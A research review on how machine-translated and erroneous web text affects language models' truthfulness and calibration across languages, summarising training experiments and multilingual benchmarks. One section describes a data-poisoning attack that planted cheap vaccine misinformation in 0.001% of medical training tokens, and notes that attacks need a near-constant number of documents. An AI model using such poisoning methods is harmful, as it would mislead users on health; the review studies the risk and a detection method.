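The web text that models process often contains contradictions. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, pretrained models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The wrong answers were random in some corpora and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others, much as a translation system might consistently misread American dates.

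Earlier studies usually compared the right answer with a single wrong one, which is misleading when the errors vary. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. The right answer beats each wrong one by 50% to 5%, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

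$$S=\frac{c}{c+w_1+w_2+\dots+w_N}$$

Here c is the model's probability for the right answer, w_1 to w_N are its probabilities for the N possible wrong answers, and S is the right answer's share. A model that reproduces the frequencies scores 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a consistent false rule. The older comparison would have given 87.4% for random errors. The table shows the scores of larger models trained on similar problems. In the last column, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, so a model could learn to predict it.

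| Parameters | No errors in training | Random errors | One consistent rule | Error depends on a digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 97.9% | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 474 million | 97.2% | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.12 billion | 98.1% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 2.16 billion | 96.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 43.1% |
| 3.08 billion | 99.0% | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

With consistent errors, the models matched the frequencies almost exactly, as the theory predicts. With random errors, they did slightly better than that, but still far worse than models trained without errors. The low scores in the last column may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a preference for the false answers. When Krestnikov counted only the right answer and the wrong answer that had appeared in training, the right answer had 65% of the probability in the 474-million-parameter model.

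The predictions about frequency also held. When 60% of the answers followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had to be far more numerous to do similar damage. With four random errors for each right answer, the 86-million-parameter models gave the right answer 36% of the probability, whereas a model that only matched frequencies would give it 20%. After training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models of this size wrote correct answers to 52.8% of problems when the errors were random and 35.5% when they were consistent.

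The one exception came from a separate experiment, in which models slightly favoured the right answer (55.6% at 86 million parameters) over a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is still unclear which kinds of consistent error a model resists.

The small advantage over random errors may not extend to names and dates. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and use them to solve new problems, but it can't work out from a rule when a clinic opened. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs after consistently changing the names in half of them (every "Paris" became "Tokyo", for example). The models preferred the true version in only 46 to 49% of pairs. A version with random changes gave no usable result, because there were too many possible false paragraphs to count. But even if models don't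 prefer true names and dates, scattered errors should usually leave the right one as the most likely answer.

### Overwriting facts a model already knows

Krestnikov trained models from scratch, whereas developers often continue pretraining a model that has already learned many facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether new text can overwrite such facts. They used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 52 well-established facts, such as that the rubber object hockey players hit is called a puck. For each fact, they chose one plausible false answer (a ball instead of a puck) and wrote many passages in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums and social media. They then continued pretraining the models on these passages alone, varying the share that gave the false answer.

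| Passages with the false answer | Model answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

Usually, 25 to 35% of the models' answers matched neither the true nor the false version, and this share hardly changed with the dose. Of the remaining answers, roughly 7 to 14% were false at the 10% dose and 36 to 51% at the 50% dose. The models came close to reproducing the new frequencies, even though their original pretraining had taught them the right answers. Their answers changed more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, so a fact's familiarity did not protect it.

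As the theory predicts for a systematic error, the models moved from the right answer to one particular wrong answer without becoming more uncertain. Early in training they could also generate justifications for the false answers, such as that helium has four protons. The change often came suddenly after a long stable period, and at the full dose it became visible after about 1,000 training steps. It may look more sudden than it was because the measure records only which of two answers is more probable, so a gradual fall in the right answer's probability from 60% to 40% would appear as a sudden flip.

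The study is also one of the few to test a second language. Churina and colleagues trained the models on English passages, then asked the same questions in English and Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages, but the English answers increasingly matched the planted falsehood, while the Russian ones were more often unclear. If mistranslated Swahili has a similar effect, most of the false answers would appear in Swahili, and the model might also become less reliable about the same facts in English. However, heavy training on such narrow text could have weakened the models' Russian even if the passages had been true.

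The models were trained on hundreds of passages about each fact and nothing else, a much higher concentration than any mistranslation on the web is likely to reach. A wrong date on a Swahili page would be surrounded by millions of other pages. The closest real case would be continued pretraining on a small collection in which one translation system had made the same mistake many times.

An ordinary truthfulness test might not detect the damage. Scores on TruthfulQA stayed largely stable, presumably because few of its questions concern the 52 altered facts.

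### Small doses of medical misinformation

Much smaller doses can cause harm if they all concern one subject. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the testers used adversarial prompts, designed to draw out harmful answers, and that scores on standard language tests did not change.

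The same share of a small language's text is only a few pages. In FineWeb2's Swahili collection, for example, 0.001% is about 5,700 words, or perhaps 15 articles of the length used in the experiment. Fifteen false articles might not do the same damage, because the number of false documents may matter more than their share. Krestnikov cites a 2025 study of deliberate attacks on language models in which the number of documents needed for an attack was nearly constant.

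Mistranslated pages also differ from planted ones in content. Alber and colleagues' articles all promoted falsehoods about the same subject, whereas translation errors are usually spread across many subjects. We can therefore infer little from their result about the effect of a wrong number in an article on boating. The result is more relevant to health advice that one system translates for many websites, if the system makes the same error each time, such as dropping a negation or misreading a unit.

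Alber and colleagues also detected 91.9% of the harmful responses by comparing the model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations between medical terms. This kind of check depends on what a text claims rather than how it reads, so it might also detect fluent mistranslations. It would need software that can reliably extract medical claims from the language in question.

### Junk text and the number of facts a model can store

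Text that isn't false can also reduce how many facts a model learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts models can store by training them on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, university, employer and other details. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information each biography contained and how many a model had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

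The researchers then mixed these biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. In most of the tests, the junk was biographies drawn from another 100 million invented people, so the model saw each person too rarely to learn anything about them. The table compares how much useful information each model stored with how much a model stored after seeing each useful fact 100 times and no junk.

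| Junk | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful information stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | about 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | about 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 1,000 people, repeated often | 100 | no loss |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | about 1/2 |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | no loss |

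For a model with 100 million parameters, a loss of this size could reduce the number of people whose details it stores from about 2 million to 100,000. All the models in the table were trained on the useful facts at least as often as the model without junk, so the junk made those facts harder to learn rather than simply displacing them.

The junk interfered most with learning rare facts, which is a concern for lower-resource languages because many facts appear only a few times in them. But the effect depends on what the junk contains. Translated advice articles are probably closer to the harmless, repetitive kind, since they restate common knowledge in predictable sentences. Random translation errors could be closer to the harmful kind, because each garbled name or number is a new "fact" that the model sees once and can't predict from anything else. A systematic error would take up less of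 the model's capacity, but the model would learn it.

In the last two rows, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography. Without being told what the token meant, the model learned during training to prioritize text that began with it, and the loss fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers suggest that developers could get the same benefit by putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every page.

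Marking all the junk with the same token also works. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this impractical for ordinary web junk, which comes from many unrelated sites. Machine-translated pages are an exception, because a developer could use traces of a translation plug-in to give pages from thousands of sites the same label. The developer could then keep these pages and let the model learn how much weight to give them.

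No one has tested whether such a label makes a model state fewer falsehoods. The experiment shows that a label helps a model store facts, but not that it helps the model choose between a right date and a wrong one, because the junk biographies never contradicted the useful ones. Labeling could also fail if nearly all the text in a language carries the same label, which is when a developer most needs it to work.

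Models may be able to distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones to some extent without labels. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the correct completion of a factual sentence a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones. A simple classifier could also separate true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy using the model's internal activations. A model with this ability might learn that badly translated pages are often wrong and keep their errors out of its other output. A clumsily translated question could then produce more of these errors than one written by a native speaker, though nobody has shown this.

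Low-quality text can also change how models reason. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four models on posts from Twitter/X. They didn't test truthfulness, but they tested the models on science questions from school exams. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 answered 57.2% of the harder questions correctly after training only on short, popular posts, and 72.1% after training on long posts that nobody had shared or liked. Without step-by-step reasoning, the scores were closer, at 41.6% and 46.2%. In 84% of the failures after junk training, the model had skipped reasoning, so the training seems to have mostly damaged reasoning rather than knowledge.

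Xing and colleagues also used a language model to label posts as junk if their content was sensational, misleading or superficial. This test is more relevant to poor source pages. Training only on these junk posts again lowered accuracy, but replacing 20% of them with better posts restored it. Translated advice articles are longer and calmer than viral posts, so this result gives little reason to expect serious harm from shallow content alone.

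### Repeated text

Early experiments on repetition supported deduplication. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so it made up about a tenth of all the tokens. A model with 800 million parameters trained on this data performed only as well as a model half its size.

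Allen-Zhu and Li found no harm from repetitive junk, but the biographies they repeated kept the same facts and changed the wording and order each time. Hernandez and colleagues repeated exact copies, and a model can spend much of its capacity memorising those word for word. They also measured how well a model predicts text in general, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts it stores.

Wording also affects whether a model can use what it has memorised. In earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models trained on only one wording of each person's biography could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it, even after training on questions about other people. When the wording varied, the models could usually answer. Forty exact reprints of a news story may therefore teach a model to recite the story without making it much better at answering questions about the event.

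The same should apply to mistakes. If one mistranslated page appears in forty identical copies, the model may repeat the error mainly when it continues that text. If a plug-in misreads dates in the same way on thousands of different pages, the error would appear in many different sentences, and the model would be more likely to give it as an answer. Churina and colleagues' false passages came in many styles, which may help explain why they were so effective. Deduplication removes identical copies but leaves errors that recur in varied text, which are probably more harmful.

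### Mismatched pairs in translation systems

An older experiment shows how bad training data can produce the translation errors in the first place. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 pairs of German and English sentences, so that about 12% of the total was mismatched. That share is realistic, since Kreutzer and colleagues found even larger shares of wrong translations in some web collections.

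Raunak and colleagues arranged the mismatched pairs in four patterns and trained a small translation system on each. Each system then translated a set of 21 sentences, and the table shows the results. In the last two patterns, these 21 sentences were also the repeated source sentences in the training data.

| Mismatched pairs | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
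| Different sources, different translations | 33% hallucinated | 14% hallucinated |
| Different sources, the same few translations | 43% hallucinated, mostly copies of training sentences | 10% hallucinated, all copies |
| The same few sources, different translations each time | 76% repeated a phrase over and over | 48% repeated a phrase |
| The same few sources, each with one wrong translation | Wrong translation reproduced exactly | Wrong translation reproduced exactly |

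The percentages are rough because 33% is only seven sentences, but the last two rows clearly differ, in a way that fits the distinction between random and systematic errors. The system often produced broken text that a simple filter could catch when a sentence had a thousand different wrong translations, but when the same wrong translation appeared a thousand times, the system learned it perfectly and wrote it fluently. Neither case included a correct translation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the system would still learn the correct translation if it appeared alongside random errors.

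The problem again did not show up in ordinary test scores. The German-to-English systems trained with mismatched pairs had BLEU scores between 33.3 and 34.0, compared with 33.7 for the system trained without them.

The errors became more common when Raunak and colleagues used the faulty systems to generate new training data, a common practice in machine translation. They had each German-to-English system translate the original training sentences, then searched the output for probable hallucinations. The search found 41 in the original human translations, 120 in the clean system's output, and 688 in the output of the system trained on a few repeated translations. It could detect only some kinds of hallucination, so the counts can be compared with each other but should not be read as error rates.

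Website owners can unintentionally repeat this process. If they publish the output of a faulty translation system, developers may later collect it as sentence pairs for training new ones. The risk is greatest for languages such as Dinka, because new systems have little other text to learn from.

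## Tests of truthfulness and calibration across languages

Tests of finished models can cover far more languages than the experiments described so far, which changed a model's training data. However, the researchers rarely know how much machine-translated text each model learned from. In these tests, models are generally less truthful and less well calibrated outside English, sometimes by a wide margin. The cause is harder to establish, because languages with a lot of machine-translated text also differ from English in many other ways.

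### Common misconceptions

In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on TruthfulQA, using professional translations of its 817 questions into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They concluded that truthfulness differed less between languages than expected, but this conclusion depends heavily on the scoring method.

The researchers used two automatic measures. The multiple-choice measure takes the total probability a model gives to the true and false reference answers and calculates the share given to the true ones. For the other measure, the model answers in its own words, and a second language model trained on human ratings judges whether the answer is truthful. The table shows the scores of the six instruction-tuned models, which were trained to follow requests.

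| | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Free answers, average | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Free answers, Gemma 2 27B (best) | 84.0 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| Free answers, Llama 3.1 8B (worst) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 55.6 | 40.6 |

Free-form answers are the better measure of truthfulness, because the judge model's scores matched human ratings much more often than the multiple-choice scores did. On free-form answers, the gap between English and Basque averages 21 points. Human raters who checked 100 answers per language saw a similar pattern. They rated 73% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers and 62% of its Basque answers as truthful, compared with 67% and 34% for Llama 3 8B.

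The other six, all base models, seemed more truthful in Galician (54.1) than in English (46.3). TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, and these models gave such answers more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician. In Basque they usually answered, often with a misconception. All of them said, for example, that cutting an earthworm in half produces two earthworms, an error that does not necessarily come from mistranslation.

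The gaps are wider in African languages. For *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) had professional translators put TruthfulQA and a school science test into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The table compares each model's English score with its average across the six languages.

| Model | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, African languages | Science, English | Science, African languages |
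|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.5% | 69.3% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 58.1% | 94.9% | 77.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 57.7% | 94.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.6% | 43.7% | 92.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73.6% | 43.5% | 95.0% | 42.9% |

Both studies tested Gemma 2 27B. Its score fell by 11 points in Basque and 30 in the African languages, although the studies used different scoring methods. The two open models in the table probably didn't understand many of the African-language questions, since they scored poorly even on school science.

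The three commercial models' scores fell further below their English levels on truthfulness than on science. In Zulu, GPT-4o scored 92.7% on science, two points below its English score, but 61.5% on truthfulness, 19 points below. GPT-4o can evidently read Zulu well enough to answer science questions, so its lower truthfulness needs another explanation. Training that teaches a model to reject popular myths in English may carry over poorly to Zulu. The questions may also translate poorly, because many depend on American law, sayings or culture.

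Neither study would detect most of the falsehoods that MT introduces, since a mistranslated dose or date is rarely a popular misconception.

### Facts in current models

The models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the best newer ones have almost closed the gap on some tasks. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5 on scientific reasoning in English and 86.1 in lower-resource languages. Open-weight models still did much worse in those languages.

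Factual knowledge remains more uneven across languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open decision models of 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages. Developers fine-tune decision models to choose between options and give a probability for each. On knowledge questions, the models' accuracy was on average 6.5 points lower outside English; it was 13 points lower in Swahili and 20 points lower in Tamil.

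*NaijaFacts* (2026) reports a test of language models on Nigerian statistics, with 100 questions in each of five languages. The six leading models tested, including Claude Opus 5, did best in English, then Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo about equally, and worst in Yoruba. Two smaller models adapted for Nigerian languages scored far lower, and their scores also fell from English to Yoruba. All the questions are about Nigeria, so a lack of Nigerian facts in the training data can't by itself explain why a model does better in English than in Yoruba. The models seem to have learned some facts that they can use in one language but not in another.

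*Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected hallucinations best in English and worst in Hindi. The test measured only detection, so it doesn't show how often the same models hallucinate when they write in Hindi.

### Calibration by language

Researchers had found the calibration gap before chatbots were in wide use. Ahuja and colleagues (2022) studied models such as XLM-R in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), they found that calibration was worse in low-resource languages and in languages structurally very different from English.

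Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, extended the comparison to newer models and over 100 languages. They tested eight models on human translations of MMLU (1,000 questions in each of 15 languages) and Belebele, a reading test. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the letter of its chosen option. The table shows some of the MMLU results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose later training was mostly in English, and Aya Expanse 8B, designed for many languages.

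| Language | Llama accuracy | Llama confidence | Llama ECE | Aya accuracy | Aya ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 4.6% | 57.4% | 20.7% |
| French | 51.3% | 41.5% | 13.9% | 53.4% | 23.8% |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | 25.8% | 53.0% | 26.5% |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 46.7% | 16.3% |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | 28.3% | 42.3% | 30.2% |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 23.8% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
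| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 30.1% |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 23.2% | 41.9% | 52.2% | 17.1% |

Llama is underconfident outside English, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%. Aya is overconfident, with an average confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 46.2% over all 15 languages. The two models have a similar ECE in German despite these opposite errors because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction.

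A model can also have a low expected calibration error (ECE) in a language where it answers few questions correctly. Llama's second-lowest ECE in the table is in Yoruba, where its accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On Belebele, it answered 32.8% of the Sesotho questions correctly with an ECE of 2.6%, and 86.8% of the German questions with an ECE of 13.4%. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance.

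Llama's Chinese result is probably a poor measure of its knowledge of Chinese. The same model answered 77 to 81% of the Chinese questions on Belebele correctly. Its average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%, but if the probabilities of four options sum to 1, the highest must be at least 25%. Llama must have given some probability to tokens other than the four letters, perhaps because it was about to answer in a different format. The same applies to Japanese, so some of Llama's apparent underconfidence may come from the way the researchers read its answers.

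The ECE figures look unusual. When ECE weights each group of answers by its size, it can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. For Aya that gap is 31 points, but its average ECE is 26.4%. The researchers may have weighted all groups equally, so that a group of five answers counted as much as a group of 500. That could also explain why Llama's ECE in Swahili is 23.8% when its average confidence and accuracy are less than a point apart. The figures are still useful for a rough comparison, but small differences between languages mean little.

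AUROC gives a more reliable result, as it does not require grouping the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means that confidence does not help distinguish them. For all eight models, AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English. Llama's fell from 80% to 64%, and a clear gap remained when Zhou and colleagues scored the full text of each option instead of its letter.

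### Weak confidence or harder questions

Part of this gap could arise because models know less in other languages. A model's confidence tends to be a poor indicator of accuracy on hard questions even in English, and a translated question may be harder for the model than the original.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested how well models' confidence predicts whether their answers are correct in 16 African languages, mainly with seven models and 500 questions translated from MMLU. The models' average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where they answered about half as many questions correctly. Grimbly then kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. The AUROC gap almost disappeared, because the models' confidence was also a poor guide to correctness on those questions.

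That comparison could hide a real weakness because it sets ordinary African-language questions against unusually hard English ones. Grimbly also compared questions that were equally hard in English, judged by the error rates of thousands of other models, and 0.16 of the original 0.22 gap remained. But the models still got more of the African-language versions wrong at almost every level of difficulty, so the result can't show whether their confidence is weaker in those languages or the questions are harder for them.

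Either way, the practical effect is large. Suppose a model may decline to answer when it is unsure, but its error rate on the questions it does answer must be no higher than in English. Under this rule, the models could answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages. They could have answered 50.8% if their confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

Rescaling the confidence figures doesn't solve this. Grimbly used a standard method to rescale confidence in each language, which cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share of answerable questions unchanged. Rescaling can lower a model's confidence in two answers from 90% and 80% to 45% and 35%, but the first answer still ranks above the second. A lower ECE after removing MT from a corpus is therefore not enough to show that the model has become better at recognising its own mistakes.

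Du and colleagues found a smaller version of the same problem in their newer and larger models. Outside English, average accuracy fell by 3.5 points but confidence fell by only 1.8. They chose a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right. Only 90.6% of Swahili answers and 90.0% of Tamil answers above the same thresholds were right, so the error rate in both languages was about twice the English rate.

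### Confident wording

Chatbot users usually see words rather than probabilities. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts asked the models to express certainty or doubt with each answer, and native speakers helped write the examples. Other people rated GPT-4o's expressions as weak, moderate or strong.

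GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. Part of this difference comes from lower accuracy in Mandarin, since GPT-4o answered 81% of the questions correctly in English and 76% in Mandarin in a separate baseline test. It also used strong wording more often in Mandarin (80% of answers) than in English (42%). In 1,000 answers in each language, a user would therefore see about 144 strongly worded errors in Mandarin (18% of 800) and 46 in English (11% of 420).

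A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the Mandarin result, because Mandarin is rich in digital text. Mandarin speakers use strong expressions more often than English speakers do, and GPT-4o may have learned that habit correctly. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, most of its expressions were weak. Machine translation may also have contributed, because the researchers used Google Translate for the French, German and Mandarin test questions.

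A model's stated confidence can be calibrated differently from its token probabilities. In the African languages, Grimbly measured an expected calibration error of 0.56 for confidence stated as a percentage and 0.43 for token probabilities, while in English the two errors were about equal. A study of how machine translation affects calibration would need to measure both.

### Amount of text and tokenisation

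The most common explanation for all these gaps is that models have too little text in most languages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and attributes poor accuracy in other languages to missing data, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that, across the languages in Belebele, Llama's AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.66 with each language's share of Common Crawl pages.

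That is a strong correlation, but the amount of text on the web can't explain why models differ in the same language. In tests by Du and colleagues, eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while 13 built on Gemma 4 lost only 4.0. Developers have access to much the same Tamil web, so what they select from it and how they train on it must matter a great deal. One base model may have learned from more Tamil text, or from cleaner text, but the study can't show which.

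Covering more languages has no clear effect on truthfulness or calibration. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models that covered more languages tended to hallucinate more. But Zhou and colleagues found a smaller calibration gap in Qwen3, whose pretraining covered 119 languages, than in Qwen2.5, which covered 29. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as many tokens, which could explain some of the difference.

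Tokenisation could disadvantage some languages even when a model is trained on equal amounts of text in each. A tokeniser built mainly on English may keep a common English word whole but split a Zulu word into five pieces, which the model must combine to recover the meaning. Bayes and colleagues suggest this as one reason for low scores in Amharic and Northern Sotho, but they did not test it.

Llama's average AUROC on MMLU was 71% in Latin-script languages and 59% in others. Script may explain part of this gap, since tokenisers often split non-Latin text into smaller pieces. However, script alone can't account for it, because the Latin-script average includes English and leaves out Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin script and scored 61% and 58%.

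Grimbly came closer to testing the effect of tokenisation by machine-translating the African-language questions into English before asking them, which removes the African-language tokens. Accuracy rose by nine percentage points, and the AUROC gap at equal English difficulty shrank by about a quarter. Tokenisation can explain at most part of that improvement, because the models also understand English better. Translation mistakes could account for some of the remaining gap, so it doesn't put a firm limit on the effect of tokenisation.

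### English-centred later training

A model's confidence also depends on what its developers did after pretraining. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* by tuning each of three base models on public collections of instructions in English and other high-resource languages. The table shows average results on a version of MMLU in 42 languages.

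| Base model | Tuning data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 32.6% | 5.1% | |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| | Tulu 3 | 35.9% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 35.4% | 4.1% | |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| | Tulu 3 | 39.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.1% | 2.3% | |
| | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
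| | Tulu 3 | 44.0% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Tuning raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points and made calibration worse in every case, especially in the smallest model. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not contain, the models became more confident while their accuracy stayed the same. On a harder test in 29 languages, however, Mistral's expected calibration error fell from 15.0% to about 13%, while its accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points.

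The last column shows that label smoothing, a small change in the tuning method, prevents most of the damage. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the correct token a probability of 100%. Label smoothing spreads a small part of that target, here 10%, evenly over all tokens, which discourages extreme confidence. It worked without extra data in lower-resource languages.

Each tuned model had the same pretraining text as its base model, including any MT, so the rise in ECE must come from the tuning. MT in pretraining might still influence how strongly tuning affects a model. To isolate an effect of MT on calibration, such as overconfidence, researchers should test base models before any later training. They would need more accurate base models than these, because average accuracies of 33 to 43% are not far above guessing, and a low ECE is easy to achieve at that level.

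Zhou and colleagues found related evidence inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers and produces its answer from the last one. When the researchers read Llama's confidence from earlier layers chosen for each language, its average AUROC rose from 64% to 73%. Those layers therefore contained better information about which answers were right than Llama's final probabilities did. The researchers attribute this to English-centred training, which they say distorts the last layer. The same method hardly changed Aya's AUROC, which fits that explanation, but they did not retrain either model to check it.

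Later training seems to affect accuracy less than overconfidence. In Du and colleagues' tests, differences between models with the same base accounted for 3% of the variation in how much accuracy fell outside English and 22% of the variation in how much overconfidence grew. MT in pretraining data is therefore a more plausible cause of wrong answers than of overconfidence, though the study didn't measure MT in any model's training data.

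### Translated tests

Mistakes in a test can create a gap in scores between languages that doesn't reflect the model's ability. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports scores on a test in 11 languages, apparently the maths benchmark MGSM, before and after corrections. Before the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French. Correcting only the questions raised the French score to 90.4%, and correcting only the software that extracts the final answer raised it to 91.2%. With both corrections, the model scored 98.8% in French and 99.6% in English.

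Such corrections may matter less in tests of facts, where models are more likely to have real gaps. But the example shows why researchers should read the wrong answers before they explain a low score. They could easily take a 15-point loss in Hausa as proof of poor training data, even though they would not blame the same loss in French on a shortage of French text.

Machine-translated questions can also make the gap between English and other languages look too small. Du and colleagues tested 25 models on the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On Belebele, average accuracy was 94.1% with human translations, 97.7% with machine translations and 98.8% in English, so using machine translations shrank the gap by more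 than three-quarters. The researchers suggest that machine translations are easier for the models because they stay closer to the English source.

Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that models scored almost the same on human and machine translations of TruthfulQA. In Basque, for example, the average score was 55.1 with the human translation and 56.1 with the machine translation. However, about 100 of the 817 answers typically changed between truthful and untruthful, and the changes cancelled out. Machine-translated questions may therefore be good enough to estimate an average but not to study errors on particular facts.

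### Local facts

A model may also fail in a language because its speakers ask about topics missing from English pages, and therefore from most translated tests. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that models were much more truthful on universal questions, such as why chameleons change colour, than on questions tied to a time or place. But the place was usually the United States, which English text covers better than anywhere else.

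*MSQA* (2026) presents factual questions that people wrote from sources in each language. Translating these questions into English and letting the models search for documents produced only modest gains. This suggests that the models lacked the knowledge to answer, since translation should have helped much more if they had only struggled to read the questions. A small comparison in French tentatively supports this. CroissantLLM, a model built around French, scored 13.1, while a general multilingual model of about the same size scored 3.6, though the two models differ in more than their French text.

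These tests and the Nigerian results indicate that two separate problems lower scores. The model lacks some local facts altogether, and it can recall others in English but not in the language of the question. Training on translated English pages could ease the second problem but not the first.

### Relating MT share to test scores

None of these studies compares a language's share of machine-translated text with models' truthfulness or calibration in that language, and none traces a false answer to a mistranslated page. The closest measure is the correlation with the number of Common Crawl pages, which does not separate machine-translated pages from others.

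A researcher could try to fill this gap with a regression over languages, for example

$$\text{score}_l=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{MT}_l+\beta_2\log(\text{text}_l)+\varepsilon_l$$

Here score_l is a model's truthfulness in language l, MT_l is the percentage of text in that language that is machine-translated, text_l is the amount of text, and ε_l is everything else that affects the score. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the score changes with each extra percentage point of machine-translated text, among languages with equal amounts of text.

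A regression that leaves out the amount of text in each language could show an effect of machine translation (MT) where none exists. Suppose that each tenfold increase in text raises the score by 10 points and lowers the MT share by 15 percentage points, and that MT does no harm. A regression on MT share alone would show the score falling by 0.67 points for each percentage point of MT, because languages with less text have both higher MT shares and lower scores.

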